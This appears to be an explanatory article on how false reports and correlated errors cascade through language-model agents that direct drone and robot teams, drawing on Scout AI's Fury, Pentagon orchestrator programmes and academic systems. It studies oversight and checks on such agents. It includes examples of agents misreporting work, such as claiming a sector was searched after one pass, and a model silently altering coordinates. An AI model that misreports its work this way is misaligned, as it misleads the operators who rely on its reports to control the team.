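# Error cascades among language-model agents that coordinate teams of drones and other uncrewed vehicles

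## How language-model agents direct a team of vehicles

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines with no pilot or driver aboard. Usually a person steers each one by remote control, or a program guides it along a preplanned route. In some recent teams, language-model agents help command the vehicles. They read an order in ordinary English, divide it into tasks, assign the tasks to vehicles and send each other messages about progress. Because the agents coordinate in plain language, one wrong sentence can start an error cascade, in which one agent's mistake leads other agents to make further mistakes.

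Researchers have published many designs for vehicle teams directed by language-model agents, mostly as simulations or prototypes, but very little about how often these teams fail. They have better failure figures for software agents that answer questions or write code. Applying those figures to drones is an inference, and how sound it is depends on how vehicle teams work.

### From an order to a moving vehicle

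A language model turns text (and, for many models, images) into more text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The agent reads messages and observations, decides what to do, and issues a message or a command, and the result becomes part of what it reads next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this software the agent's scaffolding, which includes its tools, memory and means of communication. The trained model is the agent's base model, and several agents may run copies of the same one. An agent's context is the text and images it takes as input when it produces its next output. If a fact about the mission is missing from the context, the agent has to do without it or guess.

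*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes DroneCATS, a benchmark with about the simplest control loop possible. The drone's forward camera takes a picture. Software combines the picture, the instruction (such as "go to the white car") and the agent's last five actions into a prompt. The model outputs one of four actions: fly toward a point in the image, turn on the spot, hold position and think, or declare that it has arrived. A rule-based controller converts this output into a target for the autopilot, the drone moves, and the loop starts again.

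An orchestrator is an agent that divides a mission into tasks and assigns them to other agents. It is also called a commander, coordinator or supervisor. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for search and rescue and for monitoring industrial sites. Its Coordinator agent receives the operator's command, works out the intent and divides the work into tasks. A Spatial agent looks up places on a map and the drones' live positions. A Swarm agent picks the drones and sends them out once the operator approves, an Events agent keeps the schedule, and a Summarizer agent writes up what happened. The Coordinator reads these summaries from memory as context for the next command, so a wrong summary could affect the next order.

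Retasking means changing another agent's or vehicle's assignment during a mission. In *UAVGENT* (2026), a framework for controlling drones by language, a supervisor model assigns search points in a forest to drones looking for a missing person. When the drones detect the person, it switches the mission from searching to assisting and directs every drone to the spot. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator runs again when a robot fails at a task, when an object of interest changes on the map, or when all robots have finished. The orchestrator writes the subtasks, and a linear program, a standard optimisation method, assigns them to ground robots to minimise total time.

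Designers can choose how much to leave to the language model, and the survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, by Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), favours leaving it fairly little. In the survey's account, the model interprets orders, retrieves rules and selects tools, while specialised planners and controllers remain responsible for whether a route is physically possible.

Each vehicle still runs ordinary flight or driving software beneath the language model. PX4, a widely used autopilot that also runs on rovers, boats and submarines, has an estimator that works out the vehicle's position and attitude from its sensors, a controller that corrects the difference between where the vehicle is and where it should be, and a mixer that turns the correction into commands for individual motors. Most of its motion-sensor drivers take a thousand samples a second. In the simulated defence game in *Consensus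 Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), a call to the language model took a median of two seconds, while conventional control software recalculated each vehicle's motion every tenth of a second. A language model at that pace can direct a quadcopter to a destination but would respond too slowly to keep it level.

### Three team structures

Team structure means who sends messages to whom. In the more exact definition in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a channel runs from one agent to another when the first agent's output becomes part of the second's context. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) calls three of the basic structures star, fully connected and chain. In a team of vehicles, a star is a hub with subordinates, a fully connected team is a group of peers who all hear each other, and a chain is a line of agents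 who each work on the previous agent's output.

In a hub, the orchestrator sends out tasks and receives reports, and the subordinates need not receive one another's messages. The DroneCATS commander receives the camera images from all four drones, each subordinate's last action and an overhead map. Each subordinate receives its own camera image and the commander's latest order to it, but not the operator's original request. The hub holds the shared picture, the common record of positions, findings and assignments that all agents in a team read, though a subordinate may get only its own part. Mendoza and colleagues use a map of regions and objects that records when each region was last observed. They rebuild the orchestrator's prompt from current records at every call, which stops the prompt growing without limit but makes the orchestrator heavily dependent on the map. The survey *Collaboration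 in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out that the whole team can suffer when a central planner fails. Hubs can also be stacked, as in the layers of models in Scout AI's Fury.

In a team of peers, each agent decides for itself after hearing from the others. In *AeroWeaver*, by Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), each agent is tied to one drone, and a message to another drone carries the sender's role, what it has observed, where it intends to move, or a request for the other's state. A Commander assigns roles and goals and monitors progress, but has no authority over flight. In one of the teams that Ullah and colleagues describe, the agents divide tasks by auction. Each defender scores the tasks it could take, its language model adjusts the scores within limits, and the agents exchange bids until they agree on who takes what. Peers have no single shared picture of the situation. Each agent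 builds its own from its sensors and the messages it receives, and one lost message is enough to make two agents' pictures differ. Peers also cannot always all hear each other, since *AeroWeaver*, for example, lets drones communicate only within a set radius. Some peer teams choose a hub. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots announce what they can do and then vote for a leader, which proposes the plan.

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In the pipeline designs that Han and colleagues review, a mission description becomes a list of tasks, then an assignment of tasks to drones, then routes, then a schedule, and then flight. Unless the designers add a common record, each agent receives only what the previous one passed on, so an agent near the end cannot detect what an earlier one left out. Real systems mix these shapes. The prototype of Merritt and colleagues is a hub with a short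 chain inside it, in which the Spatial agent produces coordinates and the Swarm agent turns them into orders for drones.

### A search of nine sectors

In an invented example, four drones search a valley for a missing hiker. The operator's map divides the valley into nine sectors, in three rows of three, and the hiker is in sector 5, the middle one. Each drone has its own agent, and a fifth agent, the orchestrator, runs on a ground computer. The orchestrator assigns sectors 1 and 2 to drone 1, sectors 4 and 5 to drone 2, sectors 3 and 6 to drone 3, and sectors 7 and 8 to drone 4. Sector 9 goes to whichever drone is free first. All five agents read a shared table with one row per sector.

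Drone 2 searches sector 4 properly, then makes a single pass along the western edge of sector 5. Its agent reports that the drone has searched both sectors and found nobody. The rest happens in four steps.

1. The row for sector 5 changes from "assigned" to "searched, clear". It now looks exactly like the row for sector 4, which is correct.
2. Drone 1's agent had planned to look into sector 5 on its way back from sector 2. It reads the table and drops the idea. Drone 3's agent, working in sector 6, picks up a faint warm spot just across the boundary and puts it down to a deer, since sector 5 is clear.
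3. Drone 2 looks free, so the orchestrator retasks it to sector 9. As the other drones finish, the table has no open rows left, and the orchestrator orders them home.
4. The orchestrator tells the operator that the team has searched all nine sectors and found nobody, and recommends moving on to the next valley.

Three other agents have now made a mistake because of the first one. Each adopted a false statement it received, meaning that it relied on the statement rather than merely repeating or rejecting it. Xie and colleagues count two forms of adoption: the agent's output states or implies the falsehood, or the agent's conclusion would not hold without it. Drone 1's agent is an example of the second form, because it wrote nothing about sector 5 but flew home by another route. Had it written "drone 2 says sector 5 is clear, but its track shows one pass, please confirm", it would have repeated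 the statement without adopting it. Searching the message log for the false statement would therefore flag this request for confirmation but miss the adoption that actually occurred.

The effect of this error can be calculated with the method of a conventional planner that *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) uses as a comparison. The planner gives every cell of the map an equal starting chance and lowers a cell's chance when a search there finds nothing. Suppose that the hiker is certainly in the valley, and that a proper search finds a person who is there nine times in ten. Because the nine sectors start with equal chances, each one's share after a fruitless search depends only on how likely the search was to miss a hiker who was there. That likelihood is 0.1 for the eight sectors that were properly searched. Drone 2 saw perhaps a tenth of sector 5,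 so its search had only a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of finding the hiker there and a 0.91 chance of missing them. Sector 5 therefore holds 0.91 / (0.91 + 8 × 0.1), or 53%, of the remaining probability. A planner working from the table, where all nine rows look alike, would put it at 11%.

The team's structure determines which agents could have stopped this error. In a hub, the orchestrator could request drone 2's flight track before accepting the report. Among peers, three agents receive the claim directly and any of them could challenge it, though none is assigned to do so. In a chain, the next agent might receive only the words "remaining: sector 9", which would give it no reason to question the claim about sector 5.

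### Four kinds of team error

The false report can cause the whole team to return without finding its target. Other errors can lead to the same result in quite different ways.

Suppose drone 2 does search sector 5, but trees hide the hiker from its camera. Drone 3, flying over sector 6, records a red jacket just across the boundary in sector 5. Its agent has orders about sector 6 only, so it doesn't report the jacket. The team fails even though every message in the log is true, because the sighting never reached an agent that could use it.

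Or suppose a drafting error in the operator's map leaves a strip between sectors 5 and 8 that belongs to neither. All the agents plan correctly from the map, so no drone flies over the strip. This is a shared-input error, an error in material that every agent reads.

Or suppose the hiker is lying under a grey blanket near a corner where several sectors meet. Three drones photograph the spot. Their agents run copies of one base model, and each labels the shape a rock without communicating with the others. These errors are correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would if the agents failed independently. The operator may well take the three matching reports as confirmation.

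Only the false report is contagion in the strict sense, where one agent goes wrong because another told it something false and would not have gone wrong without that message. Without drone 2's report, the row for sector 5 would have stayed open and drone 1's agent would have checked the sector on its way home. The three agents would still have seen a rock, and the map would still have had its gap, even if no messages had been sent. The red jacket case needed one more message, so a filter that makes agents slower to pass on or believe messages could make it worse.

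The shared picture makes it harder to distinguish an error that enters through one agent from one that every agent starts with. Once Drone 2's false report is in the table, every agent reads it, just as every agent reads the map. The report is still a single-agent error because it entered through one agent and the others started with nothing false in front of them, whereas the map was wrong for everyone from the start. An experiment that plants a falsehood in every agent's instructions therefore measures something different from one that plants it in a single agent's message.

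Reid and colleagues make some of the same distinctions in their guide for organisations, which is based on published research and hypothetical cases and does not measure failure rates in vehicle teams. They separate cascading failures, where agents build on one another's bad output, from "monoculture collapse", where agents that use similar models share a blind spot. Withheld facts fall partly under their category of communication failures and partly under "deficient theory of mind", where an agent fails to account for what the others know. The guide has no separate heading for shared-input errors.

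### Why a vehicle team differs from a software team

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists physical consequences among the things that set an agent's errors apart from a chatbot's. In a drone search, an error can also lead to the loss of evidence. If the orchestrator acts on a false report and sends drone 2 to sector 9, it may move away the camera best placed to show that the report was false. In a software team, by contrast, a new assignment starts another computation, and if one agent wrongly reports that a program passed its tests, a second agent can usually run them again because the program is still there.

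Going back uses flight time, which the autopilot limits. With the distance-aware return in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* switched on, the drone heads home when its estimated remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get there, plus a margin. The farther away it is, the earlier this happens, and the return continues even if the estimate improves on the way. So the orchestrator may detect its mistake about sector 5 when no drone is still able to correct it. PX4 has other failsafes for a lost data link, a lost position estimate and a breach of the geofence, a virtual boundary around the flight area. The false report would trigger none of them, because the drone is still flying safely, though to the wrong sector.

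The hiker may also walk from sector 6 into sector 4 after a drone has searched sector 4, so even a true entry can go out of date. Mendoza and colleagues deal with this by showing the orchestrator which regions have gone longest without an observation. This helps with old entries, but a new false entry would still look up to date, at least if the observation time comes from the agent's own report.

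One advantage of vehicle teams is that a drone can log its position and camera direction regardless of what its agent writes. Ordinary software could use this log to calculate how much of sector 5 the camera covered, and leave the sector marked as unsearched if coverage was below a threshold. This check would catch drone 2's error, but not that of the three agents that reported a rock when the hiker was in the picture.

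## Scout AI's Fury and the Pentagon's orchestrator programme

Scout AI, a defence company founded in California in 2024, makes Fury, software that directs mixed teams of ground vehicles and drones from orders in plain English. Fury arranges its agents in layers, so an order can pass through two language models before a vehicle moves, and a sighting can pass through the same two before reaching the commander. The public evidence about Fury comes from company statements and press reports, which describe how the team works but don't measure how often it goes wrong.

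### The February 2026 demonstration

On 18 February 2026, Scout AI released a film of a Fury team at work in central California. According to TechSpot, which draws on a report in WIRED, the mission was to strike an unarmed truck. Someone entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the plan to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model ran as a separate agent and issued commands to the software that drives or flies its vehicle. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them destroyed the truck with an explosive charge.

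Scout AI (2026) describes the steps between the order and the strike. Fury drafts a plan and submits it to the commander for approval. It then gives each vehicle its task in natural language, monitors progress and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. It combines video, vehicle data and command data into a shared view that the military calls a "common operational picture". When one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others and decides the order of the next actions. The mission ends with a battle damage assessment, a report on what the strike achieved.

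The accounts describe the human's role differently. Scout AI says a human operator was "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot reports that nobody intervened in real time. Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls the mission "fully autonomous". These descriptions are consistent if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched. But neither Scout AI nor TechSpot mentions a second human approval between the identification of the truck and the explosion. If there was none, the last approval came before any agent had decided which vehicle was the target.

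It is also unclear at which stage plain-language instructions become vehicle commands. According to Scout AI's statement, the orchestrator itself writes commands in JSON, a text format with named fields, to suit each vehicle's existing software. TechSpot reports that the smaller models issue the commands. Perhaps Fury writes JSON directly only for vehicles that carry no model of their own, but that is a guess. In both accounts, ordinary control software still drives and flies the vehicles.

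### A misread order on its way down

Nobody appears to have reported an error cascade in a Fury team, but the design is clear enough to work out how one could happen. The Pentagon's orchestrator competition provides a suitable order to use as an example. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes guidance that requires the software to understand an order to stay put, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order specifies when the vehicles should stop waiting, but not what they should do next.

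Suppose a commander gives an order to a ground vehicle and two drones, intending them to stay where they are and report anything that crosses a line. The orchestrator interprets the order as telling them to follow anything that crosses.

The first chance to catch this misreading is when the commander reviews the plan for approval. If the plan only paraphrases the order, as in "hold position; respond if a threat crosses Line Bravo", the commander will recognise the order and approve it without seeing the mistake. A map showing a drone's route running across the line would make the mistake obvious. An approval step therefore works best when the plan lists what each vehicle will physically do.

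After approval, the orchestrator sends drone 1 a task: "If a vehicle crosses Line Bravo, follow it and keep it in view." The instruction is clear and reasonable, so the drone's agent has no reason to question it unless it also has the commander's original order. The subordinates in DroneCATS don't have that order, and Scout AI's statement doesn't specify whether Fury's vehicle agents do. Passing it down would let vehicle agents spot a mismatch, but each one could also misread the order in its own way.

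The task then becomes a command with fields for the action, the object to follow and the height. Software can check that the fields are present and the numbers are within range, but a command based on a misread order would still pass. Fury can also introduce a separate error when it reads an unfamiliar vehicle's technical documentation to learn how to command it. If it mistook a height above sea level for a height above the ground, it would repeat the mistake in every command to that type of vehicle. A simulator trial should expose this error, because the vehicle would fly at the wrong height. The trial would expose the misread order only if someone had written down what the vehicles were meant to do when a threat crossed the line.

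The control software flies the drone accurately, but in the wrong direction. The software could still stop the drone with a geofence along Line Bravo, provided a person had drawn the fence or taken it from a separate source. If the orchestrator had drawn the fence to fit its own plan, there would be a gap where the plan sent the drone across the line.

The operator would see nothing unusual for a long time, because the vehicles are waiting as ordered and the mistake has no visible effect until something crosses the line. Then a drone sets off, and the display might describe this as a response to a threat. If jamming has cut the link, the operator won't even see that.

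### A mistaken identification on its way up

Suppose the team is looking for a particular truck. Drone 1 is searching a northern road and drone 2 a southern one. Drone 1 photographs a farmer's pickup half hidden by a tree, and its agent reports "Target vehicle identified" with a position, but doesn't mention that a tree blocked part of the view.

The orchestrator accepts the report, marks the target in the shared picture, retasks drone 2 to support drone 1 and orders the ground vehicle to move closer. The real truck drives away down the southern road, where there is no longer a camera. If the mission is a strike, a damage assessment that only checks whether the drone hit the vehicle at the marked position may correctly confirm the hit without testing whether it was the right truck.

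Drone 1's agent is best placed to prevent this. It could send the picture along with the label, mention that it saw only half the vehicle, and fly round to the other side before reporting an identification. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that Scout AI designed Fury to rely mainly on simple cameras rather than radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A second look would therefore probably produce another photograph rather than a measurement of the vehicle's size or shape by another kind of sensor.

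The orchestrator receives video as well as reports, so it could catch the error if it compared drone 1's picture with the commander's description of the truck before moving any vehicles. The comparison takes time, so an orchestrator might skip it when the target is moving.

Drone 2 could also provide a check if its task leaves out the false identification. The instruction "Support drone 1 at the target" would put that identification into its agent's context before its camera has the pickup in view, so "Describe the vehicle at this position" would be a better instruction. Even then, agents on the same base model might make the same mistake, like the three that reported a rock in the valley search, and the control software would not detect it.

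The operator's screen shows a target symbol and three vehicles converging on it. The operator could mistake this for agreement among three agents, though two of them are there only because the orchestrator sent them. A photograph next to the symbol would give the operator a fair chance of recognising a farm pickup, but the operator would need to look at it quickly. In TechSpot's account, only seconds passed between the drones being directed at the truck and one of them being cleared to detonate.

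### What Scout AI has published about failures

Neither Scout AI's statement on the demonstration nor TechSpot's account gives an error rate, the number of attempts or a description of a failed run. A filmed success is good evidence that the layers can work together on real hardware, which is more than a simulation shows, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. A team that succeeded only half the time would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one success to film in three attempts.

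The company probably has much better evidence. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes a tool its engineers use to review field tests, which transcribes their spoken notes and synchronises them with the vehicle's video and data. Engineers could use these records to count how often an agent labelled the wrong vehicle. To measure a cascade, they would also need the messages between agents, to tell whether drone 2 moved because of drone 1's report.

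Some outside testing is under way on the narrower question of whether the vehicles can drive themselves safely. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports contracts worth about $15.5 million in total for Scout AI and two other companies. Each was to fit its driving software to Army infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. For the same programme, Scout AI named a partner, Edge Case Research, to independently validate its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. No result from the soldiers' evaluation appears to be public. A good result would be reassuring about the lower layers, since it would show that a vehicle can drive itself without hitting things, but it wouldn't test whether an orchestrator sends the right vehicle to the right place.

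According to TechSpot, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States needs this kind of work to stay competitive, but that such models' reliability is hard to verify. Scout AI expected Fury to need at least another year of development before it was ready for deployment.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants several companies to build this kind of system. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The challenge offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a fleet (DIU, 2026). Earlier Navy events required less of the software. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*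 describes one in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another that used choreographed movements.

The work proceeds in sprints, and a company that fails to complete one drops out. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, the later ones including target acquisition and engagement. According to NextGen Defense, entrants must also combine data to coordinate the whole fleet. They will therefore need something like Fury's shared picture and will face the same problem with false entries.

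Six months from the start of testing would have been around August. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The announcement contains no failure figures, and the eventual results may be of limited use for studying error cascades if they only list who completed which sprint. The useful figures would be the number of misread orders and false identifications per mission, and how many vehicles acted on each.

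OpenAI has limited its role to translating commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI in this way, but that SpaceX and xAI were working together on the whole project.

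This limit would keep OpenAI's model out of the mistaken identification of the pickup, because another system would have to identify targets and redirect vehicles. It would not prevent a misread order, which can begin in the translation. Another sample order in the guidance is for crafts 1 to 5 to form "echelon left", a diagonal line. Spoken aloud, "one to five" sounds just like "one, two, five", and transcribing it that way would leave out crafts 3 and 4. An operator would catch the error from a read-back or by seeing on the screen that two vehicles were not moving. The Line Bravo order is harder to check because the vehicles behave correctly until the condition occurs.

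### Swarm Forge and its Crucible events

Swarm Forge, a separate Pentagon programme, tests groups of drones in the field. In its first experiment, on 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three explosive followers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader identifies what to hit, but Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. If Auterion is right, a person did the step where the pickup error would occur, so the experiment tested coordinated attack but not whether agents can identify targets correctly.

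The programme's later solicitation is more demanding. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that each entrant must operate at least four aircraft at once. Desired features include "inter-agent collaboration", in which AI agents coordinate the vehicles and assign their roles, and decentralised control, so that the loss of one system doesn't stop the rest. The aircraft should need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command". Officials also want different vendors' control software to work together. If the vendors use different base models, the drones might have fewer mistakes in common.

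Another desired feature, "in-field learning", would let the target-recognition software adjust its confidence thresholds during a mission. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer real targets but accepts more false ones. If one agent's false success led a team to lower the threshold on every drone, that error would affect all of them.

The Pentagon scheduled its second field event, Crucible 2, for 22–26 June 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the 25 companies chosen from 133 submissions. Scout AI and Auterion are on the list, though some companies were only to observe. No performance results from the event appear to be public.

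### What decentralised control protects against

The solicitation's argument for decentralised control is sound, within limits. Suppose each of four drones independently has a 10% chance of being shot down. A team that can't function without its leader has a 10% chance of losing its coordination. If any two surviving drones can carry on, the team fails only when three or four are shot down, which has a probability of 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or about 0.4%.

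Letting any drone's report redirect the whole team makes the team harder to stop but also easier to mislead. Unlike a drone that has been shot down, a mistaken one keeps sending messages. Suppose all four drones pass the farmer's pickup, each has a 10% chance of taking it for the target, and their errors are independent. If only the leader can identify targets, the chance of a false alarm is 10%. If any drone's report can redirect the team, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

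The team can recover much of this by waiting for two drones to make the identification separately. The chance of a false alarm then falls to about 5%, though a real target that only one drone can see would go unconfirmed. The 5% assumes that the drones' errors are independent. If all four run copies of one model that always err together on such a picture, the chance is 10% whether the team waits for one report or two. All the numbers here are invented, and real ones would have to come from tests. Experiments on software agents have measured the effect of a false statement at a hub, but neither Scout AI nor the Swarm Forge organisers appear to have published anything comparable.

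With decentralised control, the team doesn't depend on any single vehicle, but a false message or a fault in a model that every vehicle carries can still mislead the whole team. Protecting against those also requires a rule about what an agent must check before it acts on a report, and preferably a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same model.

Decentralised control also makes the team harder for its operator to follow. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, requires in DIU's announcement that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". An operator can read a hub's single plan, but when peers coordinate, the reason for a movement may be spread over several agents' messages, some of which may not have reached the operator. The challenge guidance covers part of this problem by providing for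 broken links and calling for displays that prevent "false assumptions of control".

A truthful explanation may not be enough, though. "Drone 2 moved because drone 1 identified the target" can accurately describe what the system did and why, even if drone 1 mistook a pickup truck for the target. To catch the error, the operator needs to see the photograph behind the identification and know how old it is and whether any other drone reached the same conclusion independently. Someone then has to check that evidence. Having a person confirm every identification would come closer to what Donovan wants, but it would bring back some of the workload that both programmes are trying to remove.

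## Research drone and robot teams run by language models

Scout AI's accounts of Fury contain no failure counts. Academic groups publish more. Their three systems from 2026 cover agents that exchange very few messages, agents that report to each other in flight, and agents that elect a leader and negotiate. Almost all of the evidence comes from simulated vehicles, and only one of the three groups also used physical robots, in eight trials per method.

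### A plan made once, on the ground

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub that turns one sentence from an operator into routes for up to five drones. For example, the operator might ask it to check some houses because one may be on fire.

1. An agent at the ground station works out what to inspect and sends an older aerial map to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The model returns waypoints, one for each building or vehicle, or an even spread over a forest or a stretch of water. The system keeps at most 15.
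2. Software rejects the answer if several of the building or vehicle points lie in a row at equal spacing, a sign that the model made them up.
3. The ground agent shows the waypoints to the operator and calls a fixed software tool, which divides them among the drones so that the longest route stays short.
4. Each drone takes a picture every 16 metres. A small model on board estimates the probability that the picture shows flames or smoke, and the drone's agent reports every picture above a threshold.
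5. The pictures and their coordinates go back to the ground agent, which passes them to the operator.

The drones do not communicate with each other, and the design does not include retasking after launch. In each mission, the ground agent and the drones' agents all used the same base model, either Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol or Qwen3.8 Max. The picture checker was a separate two-billion-parameter model, the same on every drone.

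The fixed tool in step 3 replaced code that the ground agent used to write. In a prototype, one model silently rescaled the waypoint coordinates in that code, which shifted every route. Ordinary software now does the calculation, so this error can't recur, whichever model does the planning.

The team found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%). The incidents were building fires, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills that the researchers had added to aerial images. They ran each configuration only once. They also chose the checker's questions and thresholds using the maps they tested on, so the rate would probably be lower on new maps.

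In five of the 11 failures, the model had put no waypoint near the incident. This omission affected the whole team, and more drones would not have helped because they would have divided up the same waypoints. Going from one drone to five cut the average flight time from 505 to 363 seconds but added no planned second visits. An operator might have noticed the gap on the map, but no people took part in the tests.

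In the other six failures, a drone flew over the incident but its checker did not report it. No teammate was assigned to look again, and a second drone would have carried the same checker. Neither kind of failure involved one agent convincing another of something false.

A mission counted as a success if it produced at least one correct picture. The median mission produced 37 reported pictures, and in the wildfire missions the median share that showed the fire was 57%. A mission with both of those figures would include about 16 false alarms. Here the false alarms only took up the operator's time, but in a team like Fury any of them could redirect the other vehicles.

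The model comparison gives limited evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes. With three drones, the GPT team found all 30 building fires, while the Gemini and Qwen teams missed two each, so the GPT team shared none of those misses. Sautenkov and colleagues don't report whether the Gemini and Qwen teams failed on the same maps.

### Peers that rely on each other's reports

AeroWeaver, Lou and colleagues' system with one agent per drone, depends much more on messages. Software first extracts the task, area and constraints from the operator's instruction. It then searches a library of "skills", which are pieces of flight, camera or other software, each with a written description. Each drone's agent receives skills suited to the role and goal the Commander has given it.

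After that the agents work in rounds. In each round, an agent reads its observations and the messages that reached it in the previous round, then chooses a skill and its settings. Its messages enter other agents' contexts in the next round. Lou and colleagues do not describe the Commander reassigning drones in flight. The drones adapt because each agent can choose differently every round. For example, if one drone reports that it is heading for the eastern target, its neighbour may turn west without being ordered to.

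If an agent calls a skill incorrectly, its drone holds position. This stops a malformed command, but nothing appears to check whether a message is true. A report that an area is empty would enter the next agent's context whether or not the sender had looked.

The main tests ran every team on DeepSeek V4-flash and covered nine simulated tasks, including pursuit, formation flying and delivery, with ten runs of each. They measured reward, a running score of how well the drones were doing, instead of counting successes. AeroWeaver had the highest average reward on all nine tasks. In pursuit it scored 130, against 90 for a central planner that chose every drone's action. Real drones would keep moving while the agents chose their actions, but the simulator paused for each choice and then advanced by half a second, so slow answers didn't reduce the reward.

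The researchers also removed the coordination reports, leaving only the messages that a task itself required. Scores fell on every task, and on five of them they fell more than when the researchers removed either of the other two components they tested. The paper gives relative scores, but the raw rewards can be calculated from its scaling factors. In pursuit, the reward fell slightly, from 130 to about 126. In goal concealment, where drones must reach a target without revealing it to an adversary, the peers averaged −0.25 with the reports, better than the central planner's −1.06, but about −5.6 without them.

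Agents that depend this heavily on reports are probably vulnerable to false ones, as drone 1's agent was in the valley search, but the experiment doesn't show how vulnerable.

An error in AeroWeaver could also spread through the memory that drones with the same role share. This memory records which skills earned high rewards, and the system uses it to adjust each agent's choices. Suppose it holds three records of a drone that held position and earned 2, and one of a drone that moved in and earned 10. The system multiplies the difference of 8 by 0.8 and adds the result, 6.4, to the log-probability of "move in" relative to "hold position". The agent would then move in unless its model had given holding position more than about 600 times the probability of moving in (*e*^6.4).

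If the reward of 10 was a mistake, it could mislead every drone in that role even if the drones exchanged no messages. In the simulator, a scoring function calculates rewards using the true state of the world. On real drones, someone would have to work them out from sensor data or the agents' own reports.

### Robots that elect a leader

*DynaHMRC* describes teams of up to four kinds of robot: a fixed arm, a wheeled robot, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a drone with a suction gripper. The robots search a set of rooms for items, then pack objects into a tray, sort coloured shapes or make sandwiches. Only the fixed arm may put an item in its final place, and the robots learn this rule only when they break it.

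Once the robots have described their abilities, each proposes a division of work and gives a speech on why it should lead. They hold up to three rounds of voting, and another language model settles any remaining tie. The winner's plan goes into every robot's context. Each robot then chooses one action at a time, such as going to a cupboard, picking up an object or sending a message. At fixed intervals, the robots summarise their progress and say what they intend to do next, and the leader writes a new plan.

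The researchers call this system decentralised, in that each robot chooses its own actions. But the same leader writes every new plan and all the robots read it, so a mistake in the plan would reach the whole team, much as it would in a team run from a central hub. The robots also share a base model, which is GPT-4o in one version and Qwen3-4B in the other. Qwen3-4B is a small model that the researchers trained further on examples of this kind of work.

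Regular discussions can change what a robot does, and so can a teammate's request. The experiments add four disruptions that force the team to divide the work again: the list of target objects changes, a robot loses access to an area, a new robot joins, or a robot drops out without warning.

Each robot stores incoming messages in its memory without a separate step to check them first. The memory holds the last ten entries of each kind. The check comes when the robot acts and the simulator reports whether the action worked and, if not, why. The simulator also gives every robot an up-to-date list of the objects already in place, so if a teammate falsely claimed that the bowl was in the tray, the claim would appear in the same context as a correct list.

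Physical robots have no simulator to supply that list. In the real trials, GPT-4o judged from camera pictures whether each action had succeeded, and the researchers recorded wrong judgements among the failures. The version with the trained Qwen model completed all eight real trials, and the GPT-4o version completed five. In simulation, the Qwen version's success rate averaged 86% across undisturbed runs and the four disruptions, and the GPT-4o version's averaged 77%.

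The researchers removed parts of the Qwen version to see which mattered. In undisturbed runs, removing feedback on actions hurt most, lowering success from 85% to 52%. Success fell to 72% without a leader, 74% without the periodic discussions, and only to 83% without the stored history. The effect of feedback is encouraging for any design that checks agents against outside evidence, although part of the loss must come from robots not knowing that their own grasp had failed. The researchers did not test a version without messages between robots.

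A longer memory could make old information more harmful. When the researchers increased the GPT-4o version's memory from 10 entries to 15 on the packing task, success rose from 65% to 89% with a fixed goal but fell from 71% to 56% when the goal changed during the run. They attribute the fall to outdated targets that stayed in the robots' contexts.

### Which of these failures spread

*DynaHMRC* lists eight kinds of failure observed in its teams, with examples but no count of each. Many look like problems between agents, but few of the examples are clearly error cascades.

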